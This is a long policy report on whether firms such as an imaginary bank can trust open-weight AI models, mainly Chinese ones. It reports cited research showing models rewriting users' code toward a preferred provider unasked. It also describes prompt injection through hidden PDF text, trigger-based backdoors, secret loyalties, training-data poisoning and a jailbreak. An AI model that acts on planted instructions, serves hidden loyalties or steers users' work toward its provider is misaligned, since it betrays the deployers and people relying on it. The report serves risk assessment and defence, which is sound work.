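# Open-weight AI models in regulated industries: can a deployer verify whose interests a model serves?

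## Providers, deployers and open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. The training data is usually not released. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have released open-weight large language models, which read and write text and can operate other software. A model's provider is the organisation that trained it and either released it or sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model and answers for the results. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, run only through a service that the provider or its licensed host controls.

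Open-weight models appeal to banks, hospitals, insurers and power companies because a capable model can run on the firm's own machines, next to records that the firm may not freely send elsewhere. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them like source code to find out whose interests the model will serve. That is true of a model from any country. Chinese models have drawn most of the political attention, partly because there is so much to gain from using them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, concluded that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts, or even pulled ahead, in capability and adoption.

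### What comes with the download

A model needs other components besides its weights to run. A tokenizer turns text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model processes. A prompt template marks where the deployer's instructions end and the document for review begins. Configuration files and code connect these parts, and a licence sets the terms of use. A user's copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for instance, contains a licence, a prompt template, configuration files and several Python programs alongside the weights.

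Errors in these smaller parts can change what the model receives. Moonshot AI's later model, Kimi K3, has no separate template file. Its prompt format is in a Python program, which the deployer's software can use only with a setting that lets the provider's code run on the deployer's machine. A volunteer wrote a substitute template for Moonshot's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. He found that another group's version, uploaded hours after the release, differed from the original in every conversation that gave the model tools. He also found that the original program drops any message labelled as coming from a "developer", a label that OpenAI now prefers for standing instructions in its interface. A deployer who used that label would lose its instructions without seeing an error message. Such faults are unrelated to whose interests the model serves, and an engineer can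 find them by reading the code.

Providers normally don't publish the training data or a record of the training that shows which data they selected, which other models generated part of it, what they rewarded and in what order. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open data and from an open pipeline, meaning the code and documentation that show how the provider built the model. Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 offer only the weights. A few models, including OLMo from the American institute Ai2, offer all three, but even then an outsider cannot in practice confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

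A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model also lacks a vendor contract. Under the Kimi K3 licence, Moonshot AI supplies the model and its output "as is", without warranty, and accepts no liability for damages. Two other conditions in the licence don't apply to internal use. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, and very large commercial products must display the model's name. Use is no longer internal once the model's outputs reach third parties, so a lender that sent the model's assessments to borrowers would have to check whether these conditions applied. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that open-weight licences are increasingly custom-made, unlike the standard licences of open-source software, and that firms running their own copy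 may have no provider to indemnify them for infringing, inaccurate or discriminatory output.

### An imaginary bank

In this invented example, a mid-sized bank wants a model for two jobs. The first is to review 50,000 loan documents a month, each about 20,000 tokens long (very roughly 15,000 English words), for a total of about one billion tokens. The second is to help its programmers, who maintain the software that moves customers' money. The candidates include Chinese and American open-weight models and a closed American one.

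Size limits a deployer's choice of models before any question of trust comes up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model activates 104 billion at a time. This saves computation, but the machine must still hold all the parameters in memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, which requires a cluster of specialised chips. The bank might well prefer a smaller model, or pay somebody else to run the large one.

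### Where the model runs

The simplest option is to use the provider's own service. Under DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China, may use what they type to train and improve its technology, and may share data with law enforcement and public authorities where it believes in good faith that this is necessary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a European user's data goes straight to servers in China, with no European company in between. The policy covers DeepSeek's own apps and websites. Under it, a business that builds a product on DeepSeek's developer platform sets the privacy terms for its own customers, so the bank would have to examine the platform's terms separately.

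A domestic cloud host breaks that link. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) that customers could run models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and the maker of GLM on its own service. According to its *Data protection* page, AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that its own staff operate, and the providers cannot access those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and the model's answers. The host is still an outside party, however, and for some models AWS keeps inputs and outputs for its own employees to review because the provider requires it as a condition of access. A bank that uses such a host has a domestic company to contract with and supervise.

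Self-hosting means running the model on infrastructure the deployer controls, so the loan documents stay inside the bank. The provider cannot switch the model off because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, nobody can withdraw weights from a user who has the machines to run them. The provider also cannot change the model, since a file on the bank's own disk stays the same until the bank replaces it. A customer of a closed service, by contrast, has to trust that the service delivers the advertised model and that the next update will not alter its behaviour. The drawback of self-hosting is that known weaknesses stay in the file too, and Cooley notes that the deployer becomes responsible for securing, monitoring and maintaining the system.

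All this addresses data risk, the risk that information leaves the deployer's control. Behaviour risk is the risk that the model acts against the deployer's interests while performing its tasks. It comes mainly from what training put into the weights, which stay the same wherever the model is hosted.

Some behaviour that users attribute to a model comes from the service around it. When *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on political material, Moonshot's own interface blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China with a content-filter error, which is different from a refusal by Kimi K3 itself. A bank running its own copy of the model would not encounter that filter. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of ten American, Chinese and community-built models, found that Chinese models refused more often when an otherwise identical request concerned China, and the gap appeared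 among open-weight models too. Its experiments could not cleanly separate the model's behaviour from the service's. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites better evidence that some of the behaviour comes from the weights. In that research, the political censorship of DeepSeek's R1 model carried over into models distilled from it, meaning models trained on its outputs.

A deployer can change such behaviour, but only once it knows about it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups retrained or edited R1 to answer questions it had refused, with little loss of ability elsewhere. The fix can be partial. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that a model still showed a bias about Taiwan after its refusals were removed, and that the bias varied with the Chinese script used in the question.

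Public argument often treats the two risks as one. In a letter to Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China raised both the security of American customers' data and censorship and manipulation in Chinese models' output. Where Airbnb runs the model greatly affects the first risk but hardly affects the second. The two overlap only if the bank lets its self-hosted model send e-mail or open web pages. A badly behaved model could then send data out itself, and self-hosting would no longer be enough to protect the data. The provider's program code needs the same caution, though a reviewer can read it, and it can't send data out from a machine without an internet connection.

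### What it means for a model to serve its deployer

For the bank, a model is aligned with its deployer if it pursues the deployer's lawful purposes on every input it will meet, and does not favour its provider or a third party against them. Because only lawful purposes count, a model that declines to help the bank hide a fee from borrowers has not failed the test. The standard is severe because it covers every input. If a model misjudged one loan file in 10,000 to somebody's advantage, it would misjudge five files a month at the bank's volume, yet a trial on 1,000 randomly chosen files would miss the problem about nine times in ten. That estimate assumes that the bad cases are randomly distributed, and a person who planted them would have no reason to distribute them that way.

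When a model lets its deployer down, five quite different things may be wrong with it.

| Problem | What it is | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Poor capability | The model makes mistakes that favour nobody in particular | It overlooks a large final payment in a loan agreement and understates the borrower's debt |
| Weak resistance to manipulation | An outsider's input turns the model against the deployer | A borrower hides white text in a PDF that instructs the model to report the income as verified |
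| Provider bias | The model tends to favour its provider or the provider's government, and ordinary testing can reveal it | Asked for a way to store files, the coding assistant keeps choosing its provider's own cloud |
| Backdoor | Somebody planted behaviour that appears only with a particular input, the trigger | The model approves any file that carries a certain broker's reference number |
| Secret loyalty | The model has a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's, company's or state's interests | It works out which borrowers compete with a favoured conglomerate and marks them down slightly, in whatever way suits the file |

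Poor capability is the most common problem, and a model can be perfectly aligned with the bank and still be too weak for the work. The borrower's hidden text is harder to classify. The model favours a third party on that one file, so alignment fails by the strict definition. But nobody tampered with the weights, and the borrower could have tried the same trick on a model from any provider. Zingg and colleagues find that attackers who can study the weights succeed more often, so open weights make the trick easier if the borrower knows which model the bank runs.

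Researchers have measured provider bias in models already on the market. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models programming tasks in which several companies' services would do equally well. Ten of the models came from providers tied to one of those companies (Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba), while three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such tie and served as controls. For each task the researchers took the share of a model's outputs that used its own provider's services and subtracted the same share among the controls:

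bias = (own-provider share for the model) − (share for that provider among the controls)

Averaged over 20 scenarios, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own side, of up to 18.8 percentage points. For example, if the controls chose Google in 40% of outputs and a Google model did so in 55%, the bias would be 15 points. When the models worked as agents, building a small project of ten files on their own, the largest bias rose to 39.2 points. The models also tended to keep using a provider they had chosen early on. In the strongest case, 90.3% of later choices stayed with that provider, although nothing in the earlier file required it.

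This is the most concrete of the five problems for the bank's programmers, and it involves American providers as much as Alibaba. The numbers do not establish intent, since a model's training data may simply have included more documentation for its maker's products. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) uses "provider bias" more broadly, for a preference towards any particular service company, and records cases in which models rewrote a user's existing code to use a preferred service the user had not asked for.

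Backdoors and secret loyalties are both deliberate and concealed. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The actor may be a state, a company or a single executive. Some loyalties operate only after the model receives a password, while others operate in every conversation. The model may take one fixed action or select different actions to advance the actor's interests. The narrowest loyalties overlap with backdoors, because a hidden trigger can be the mechanism that makes a model serve those interests.

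In *AI Integrity*, a report on sabotage and subversion of AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that simple backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme persistently for a hidden master. They expect that this could change soon. They think an attacker might poison the training data in exactly the same way to produce either a simple backdoor or a scheming model, and that the result would depend on how capable the model was.

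Criminals' use of open models is separate from all five. A fraudster can download a model, strip out its safeguards cheaply and use it to forge payslips or write convincing e-mails to the bank's customers. The fraudster is then the deployer, and his copy does what he wants. The bank faces those forgeries whichever model it uses for loan reviews, even if it uses none.

### Two questions inside "foreign or domestic"

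A bank that asks whether a model is foreign usually wants to know what the provider wants and what the provider's government can compel it to do. Either can be a cause for concern when the other is not.

Providers' aims appear to be mostly commercial. Stanford HAI describes a wide range of Chinese companies with differing plans for making money from free models and substantial but not guaranteed state support. A company that gives away a model and sells cloud services has a reason to favor code that calls those services, whether the company is Chinese or American. Individuals inside a company may have other aims. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need.

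*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* quotes Chinese rules that require generative-AI services offered to the public to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country". These rules openly regulate political content and are not evidence that any official has ordered a provider to train a hidden loyalty into a model's weights. They don't apply to a bank's private copy of a model, but a provider that trains one model for both public services and private use may pass on the effects of the rules to everyone. Loan files seldom touch on these subjects, though a file from a borrower in Taipei might. American providers are also subject to their own country's laws and court orders, and both governments are foreign to a bank in Frankfurt.

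When a bank hosts a model itself, this limits what a government can achieve by compelling the provider. The government can order the provider to hand over the data it holds, but the provider holds none of the bank's data. It can also order a change to the next version, but the change reaches the bank only if the bank installs that version. To influence the copy the bank already runs, the government would have to have pressured the provider before the bank downloaded it.

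A developer's nationality is also an unreliable guide to who shaped a model's weights. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* notes that Nvidia, an American company, lists material generated with Chinese developers' models among the training data for one of its models. Outsiders can influence training data too. Banerjee and Aarne report that a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their report opens with an imagined attack, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison an American company's coding model and major American banks are among the firms that install its flawed code.

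## What usage data and company disclosures show about adoption

Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, but measures of that use differ by a factor of ten. On one popular service, open-weight models received 60% of American customers' token requests in August 2026. In another dataset, about 6% of businesses that bought AI in July were paying for the kind of platform that supplies such models. Both figures can be right because they measure different things, and neither includes models that a bank runs on machines it already owns.

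### Tokens, customers and downloads

The 60% figure comes from OpenRouter, an American company that passes its customers' requests to whichever AI model they choose. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports it as the share going to all open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Two trade publication articles, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* and OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*, attribute 60% or nearly 60% to Chinese models alone. If Uren is correct, the Chinese share could be anywhere from just over 30% to just under 60%.

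OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical. A company that buys everything from OpenAI has little need for a router, so the companies that use one are more likely to be looking for cheap models. Two House committees that investigated the subject warned of the opposite error, that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since a company can download the weights and run them without a router.

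Tokens are also a poor guide to money. According to the committees, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every closed model on OpenRouter cost 30 times as much as every open one, the open models' 60% of tokens would bring in less than 5% of the spending:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 30) = 4.8%

With a tenfold difference in price, the share of spending would be 13%.

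Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks what its customers pay for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms run open models for a fee. Anthropic's share in the same index was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. The 6.1% may include customers who use only American or French models on those platforms, and each business counts equally, however much it spends. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told IT Brew that spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, with spikes whenever a new Chinese model attracted attention.

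Download counts suggest a bigger role for Chinese models. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). According to AI Productivity's account of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen (models made by further training or altering it), and Qwen is ahead of Meta's Llama in total downloads.

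Download counts do not measure how much a model is used. Automated systems may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a bank could download a model once and use it in every branch. A count of derivatives gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a hospital's working system.

Between 16% and 24% of start-ups that pitched to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Chinese open models, according to figures from Martin Casado, a partner there. The claim in late 2025 that 80% of American AI start-ups used Chinese models came from a misunderstanding of his remarks. He later explained that the 80% applied only to applicants using open models, who made up 20% to 30% of the total. CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* prints this correction but also repeats the uncorrected claim in its opening summary.

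### What three companies told Congress

The most detailed evidence about named companies comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. According to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also assessed whether American policy did enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

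Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The lawmakers' committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

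Airbnb gave flexibility as one reason for its choice, telling the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility". Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. CIW News counts 13 models at Airbnb, including some from OpenAI and Google, and reports that the company's AI system cut the average time to resolve a customer's problem from nearly three hours to six seconds. With so many models in use, an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from Qwen, or whether another model would have done as well.

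DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. That minimum adds up to only $125,000 across all 25, so the count is better evidence of how widely DoorDash's engineers experimented than of how much the company depends on these models.

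DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Its code review system sends harder tasks to an American frontier model and lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, according to Eastern Mirror's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*. DoorDash said this arrangement worked better than its previous one and cost less.

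In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes Cursor, released its flagship coding model, Composer 2, under its own brand after building it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A bank whose programmers used Cursor could have been relying on Chinese weights without having chosen a Chinese model, and a list of the bank's downloads would not have revealed it. SpaceX bought Cursor in August. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

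These three companies are examples of what is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Each had drawn attention for using Chinese models before the committees approached it, and the committees call the cases illustrative. Mistakes can also have different consequences in a regulated industry. A bad summary of a support call may annoy an Airbnb guest, while a bad summary of a loan file may lead a bank to lend to someone who cannot repay.

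### Banks, hospitals and utilities

None of the usage figures above separates regulated industries from the rest. IT Brew reports that open-weight models are "far from the norm" in large companies but more popular in highly regulated industries, and gives no percentage for either. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told IT Brew that open models most interested businesses in heavily regulated fields such as finance and health care, where keeping data on local machines matters, and businesses that have finished their first trials and now want to cut the cost of running AI at scale.

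In 2025, Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reported that Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation (OCBC) in Singapore had developed around 30 internal tools with open models. It used Google's Gemma, an American open model, to summarise documents, Qwen to help write computer code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. These uses closely match the imaginary bank's two jobs. OCBC said it avoided tying itself to any one model and could switch when it preferred a new release.

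Other evidence from finance is less specific. *DeepSeek success spurs banks to consider do-it-yourself AI*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that some banks were looking again at building their own language models, which they hoped would suit core banking work better and be easier to control. This interest does not establish that the banks deployed such models. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, lists Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto company Coinbase, among technology executives who publicly promote Chinese models as a way to cut costs.

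Two companies in legal and professional information have gone further by building their own models on open-weight ones. According to Nolan, Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a system called Snowdon and built its in-house model, Thomson-1, on Snowdon. Thomson-1 will take over document-review tasks that previously ran on Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, trained its Harvey Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Reviewing contracts resembles reviewing loan agreements, so these cases may be a better guide for the bank than Airbnb's chatbot.

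For hospitals and utilities, the public discussion contains more predictions than cases. In Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, Kevin Cochrane of the cloud company Vultr expects pharmaceutical companies to use open-weight models for clinical trial data, but he names no company that has done so. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities would ignore security to lower upfront costs, but he named no utility. The House Homeland Security Committee recounts in its foreword how an attacker breached several large South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, but this doesn't show that the banks themselves had adopted a Chinese model.

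### The argument for a Chinese model

Companies give many reasons for using these models, and the case for choosing a Chinese one comes down to four claims:

1. A more capable model gives a firm an edge over its competitors.
2. Closed models do not suit some of the firm's data or its budget.
3. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.
4. No other open-weight model is good enough for the work.

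If all four are true of a job, a firm has a good reason to use a Chinese model for it, unless the risks outweigh the benefit. They may be true of only some jobs in the same firm.

Kharazian concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. In Ramp's data for the summer of 2026, Fable 5 accounted for just 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, although Nolan describes it as probably the most advanced model on the market at the time. Some firms do put capability first. Rajeev Singh, who runs the work-management company Smartsheet, told IT Brew that his firm was favouring frontier models despite the cost because it needed to reach the market quickly, and that it would look for savings as its volume grew.

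If a model only has to be good enough, the case for an expensive closed model is weaker. That helps cheap Chinese models, but also any other adequate model. A bank that accepts less than the best closed model can't insist on the best open one without explaining how its advantage would improve loan reviews.

Cochrane guesses that about 20% of companies' AI workloads involve data so sensitive that they will run on open models under the company's own control, and that the other 80% will run on frontier providers' services. His company rents out the computers for such sensitive work, so he has a commercial interest in the estimate. John Mao of Vast Data, a data company that also sells to these customers, told Fierce Network that he didn't think they cared whether the weights were open or closed as long as they had assurances about how others would use their data. If he is right, a closed model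 with a strong enough contract might satisfy them.

Closed providers find it harder to match the control that open weights give a deployer over the model itself. Stanford HAI points out that open weights let a developer modify a model and deploy it while keeping ownership of the data environment. A firm that holds the weights also doesn't have to worry about a provider cutting off its access. Closed models still allow some customisation. Harvey, for example, built its product by customising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before it turned to Kimi K3.

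The evidence that Chinese labs lead in open-weight models is fairly strong. Nolan cites Hugging Face's finding that they produced the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026. She writes that the recent American challengers, from Thinking Machines Lab and Meta, have generally not matched Kimi K3 in scale or in appeal to developers. Uren also includes Nvidia among the American companies with open-weight models and judges all their models weaker than the Chinese ones. OpenAI released its own open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

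The House committees reviewed an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Bot Mutiny, which reports this ranking, does not identify the other three models above it. They may have been closed models or open-weight models from another country, such as those from Mistral in France. The ranking therefore supports a comparison between Chinese and American models, but a European bank could not use it to rule out Mistral.

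Chinese open models have also come close to closed ones in some areas. Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading proprietary systems in coding and agentic work when it was released. Harvey says its version of Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, but Harvey is describing its own product and comparing a model trained for legal work with general ones. In cybersecurity, the House Homeland Security Committee reports an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

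Overall rankings may not help the hypothetical bank much. The top-ranked models are often too large for it to host, and the best large model and the best mid-sized model may come from different countries.

The claim that Chinese open-weight models have no substitutes is the weakest of the four. The House committees conclude that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. But DoorDash could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which suggests that at least some of them have substitutes. The published accounts don't specify which models it would switch to, and some might also be Chinese. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, has been evaluating Inkling, an American open model from Thinking Machines Lab. Tanium found it on a par with closed models for some tasks. Kaur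 told IT Brew that Chinese models "tend to perform better" but that she wasn't sure her company wanted to supply them to its customers.

A firm can become more dependent on a model after choosing it. DoorDash's six-month estimate applied to a model that its engineers had built into a larger system, whose other parts presumably had to suit that model's behavior. Shekar Ayyar, who runs the networking company Arrcus, warned in Fierce Network's article that Western governments might later ban Chinese models as they banned Huawei's equipment. China's commerce ministry was also reportedly considering export controls on model weights. A bank would keep any copy it had already downloaded but might not be able to get the next version, so it has reason to consider how easily it could replace a model before adopting it.

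### What the bank would save

The bank would pay $4,000 a month to process the billion tokens in its loan files at $4 per million tokens, an illustrative price for a closed model. The table compares this with prices that Nolan reported in August 2026. Her figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are approximate and do not separate input prices from output prices.

| Model | Price per million tokens | One billion tokens a month | Each loan document |
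|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | about $10 | $10,000 | 20 cents |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | about $5 | $5,000 | 10 cents |
| Illustrative closed model | $4 | $4,000 | 8 cents |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 for input | $150 | 0.3 cents |

A 500-token summary of each document would add only $12.50 a month at GLM-5.3-Flash's output price of $0.50 per million tokens. On input alone, the illustrative closed model costs nearly 27 times as much as the Chinese one, yet the bank saves only $3,850 a month, or $46,200 a year, by using the Chinese model.

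The cheaper model saves 7.7 cents per document, which a bank could easily lose through slightly worse work. If a loan officer's time costs $60 an hour, one extra minute of checking for every 13 documents cancels the saving.

The $0.15 is also the price of Z.ai's own service, and using that service would mean sending the loan files to Z.ai. A domestic cloud host would set its own price, which could include a fee to the model's developer even if the weights are free to download. Moonshot AI, for example, has been seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises.

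Self-hosting replaces the price per token with the cost of machines and staff. Uren notes that the House committees did not estimate this cost, so the figures here are assumptions. If the bank rented a server with eight AI chips at $3 per chip per hour and left it on all month, it would pay about $17,500, more than four times the closed model's bill for the loan files. To break even, it would need to process about 4.4 billion tokens a month. Running the server only for overnight batches would cost less, and a bank with idle machines of its own might spend very little. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need more hardware.

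Then someone has to test the model. Kaur told IT Brew that a company starting with open models has to decide which model to use, how to host it and which tasks to begin with. IT Brew adds that models with undisclosed training data need rigorous evaluation. Closed models need testing too, so only the extra testing counts as an added cost of the open one. If a specialist costs the bank $200,000 a year, the annual saving on loan reviews pays for about twelve weeks of that person's time. Six months of extra testing would cost $100,000, more than two years of savings.

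The programmers could change the calculation, because a coding agent rereads large amounts of code as it works and can use far more tokens than a document summary does. Suppose 300 programmers each used ten million tokens a day for 21 working days. Together they'd use 63 billion tokens a month, which would cost $252,000 at $4 per million and $9,450 at $0.15. Discounts for repeated text would lower both bills, but the difference could still run to millions of dollars a year, enough to pay for servers, specialists and thorough testing. Airbnb's customer service is in a similar position. Each month it summarises about 150 times as many cases and calls as the bank has loan documents, although each one is probably much shorter.

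Prices might not stay this low. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are losing heavily with state support, and that licence terms have become stricter for some large commercial users. DeepSeek did lose 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Nolan relays, but it had a gross margin of 82.9% on API access to its models. Customers were therefore paying much more than the direct cost of serving them, and DeepSeek's losses came from its other spending.

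For the loan files, then, price is a weak reason to choose a Chinese model over a closed one. The need to keep records inside the bank is a much better reason to choose an open model. An American or French open model would meet that need equally well if it read loan agreements accurately enough, which the bank can check by testing every candidate on the same 1,000 files. The tokens for such a trial would cost $80 even at the closed model's price, and most of the expense would be the loan officers' time checking the answers.

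## Case reports of conflict between providers and customers

Most of the well-documented conflicts of 2025 and 2026 were about access or permitted uses, and many involved American companies and authorities. A bank can lose access to a working model because the provider withdraws it or a government orders the provider to withdraw it. This risk differs from hidden behaviour because the bank notices the loss at once and could not have predicted it by examining the model.

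### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

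The government wanted to keep the models away from foreigners, while Anthropic and its customers wanted the service to continue. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended, and the government never published its letter.

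The legal basis was also unclear. The National Law Review reports that the department relied on export-control law and on rules about military-intelligence uses. Members of Congress understood that it had invoked powers over emerging technologies, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

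Two weeks later the department dropped the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions that month.

If the imaginary bank had been using Fable to review its loan files, about 32,000 documents would have piled up during those 19 days. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the bank could have switched to one if it had already checked that it read loan agreements well enough. A self-hosted model would have kept running, but Anthropic doesn't offer Fable's weights. Testing Fable beforehand would not have revealed the problem, which was unrelated to how well it handled loan files.

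The same statement discloses a less visible conflict, which a bank could have found by reading the terms. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that this policy has "real costs" for its relations with customers. A bank that is not allowed to leave loan records with an outside company could not have used Fable to work with those records, even before the government became involved.

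### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for Cursor's maker, Anysphere, according to Shah and Kalia (2026). On 28 August 2026, soon after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It accused Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought Twitter. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

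OpenAI also sells a rival coding tool, Codex. In *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC concluded that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI acknowledged that the people most affected would be the programmers who used its models in Cursor. IDC notes that they could still have used supported models through their own OpenAI accounts, so the cutoff would have inconvenienced some and required others to negotiate a new contract.

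OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access on the day of the deadline without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that OpenAI had obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and according to Clubic, OpenAI has not explained why it reversed its decision.

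A bank whose programmers used Cursor would have depended on a contract between two other companies. It probably couldn't have read the change-of-owner clause, and testing the models would not have helped. It could have asked Cursor how much notice each model provider had to give. OpenAI gave 11 weeks' notice, while DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months. OpenAI could not have cut off a coding model running on the bank's own machines, or Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Moonshot AI's weights.

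### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The third American dispute was between Anthropic and a government customer, the defence department, now called the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

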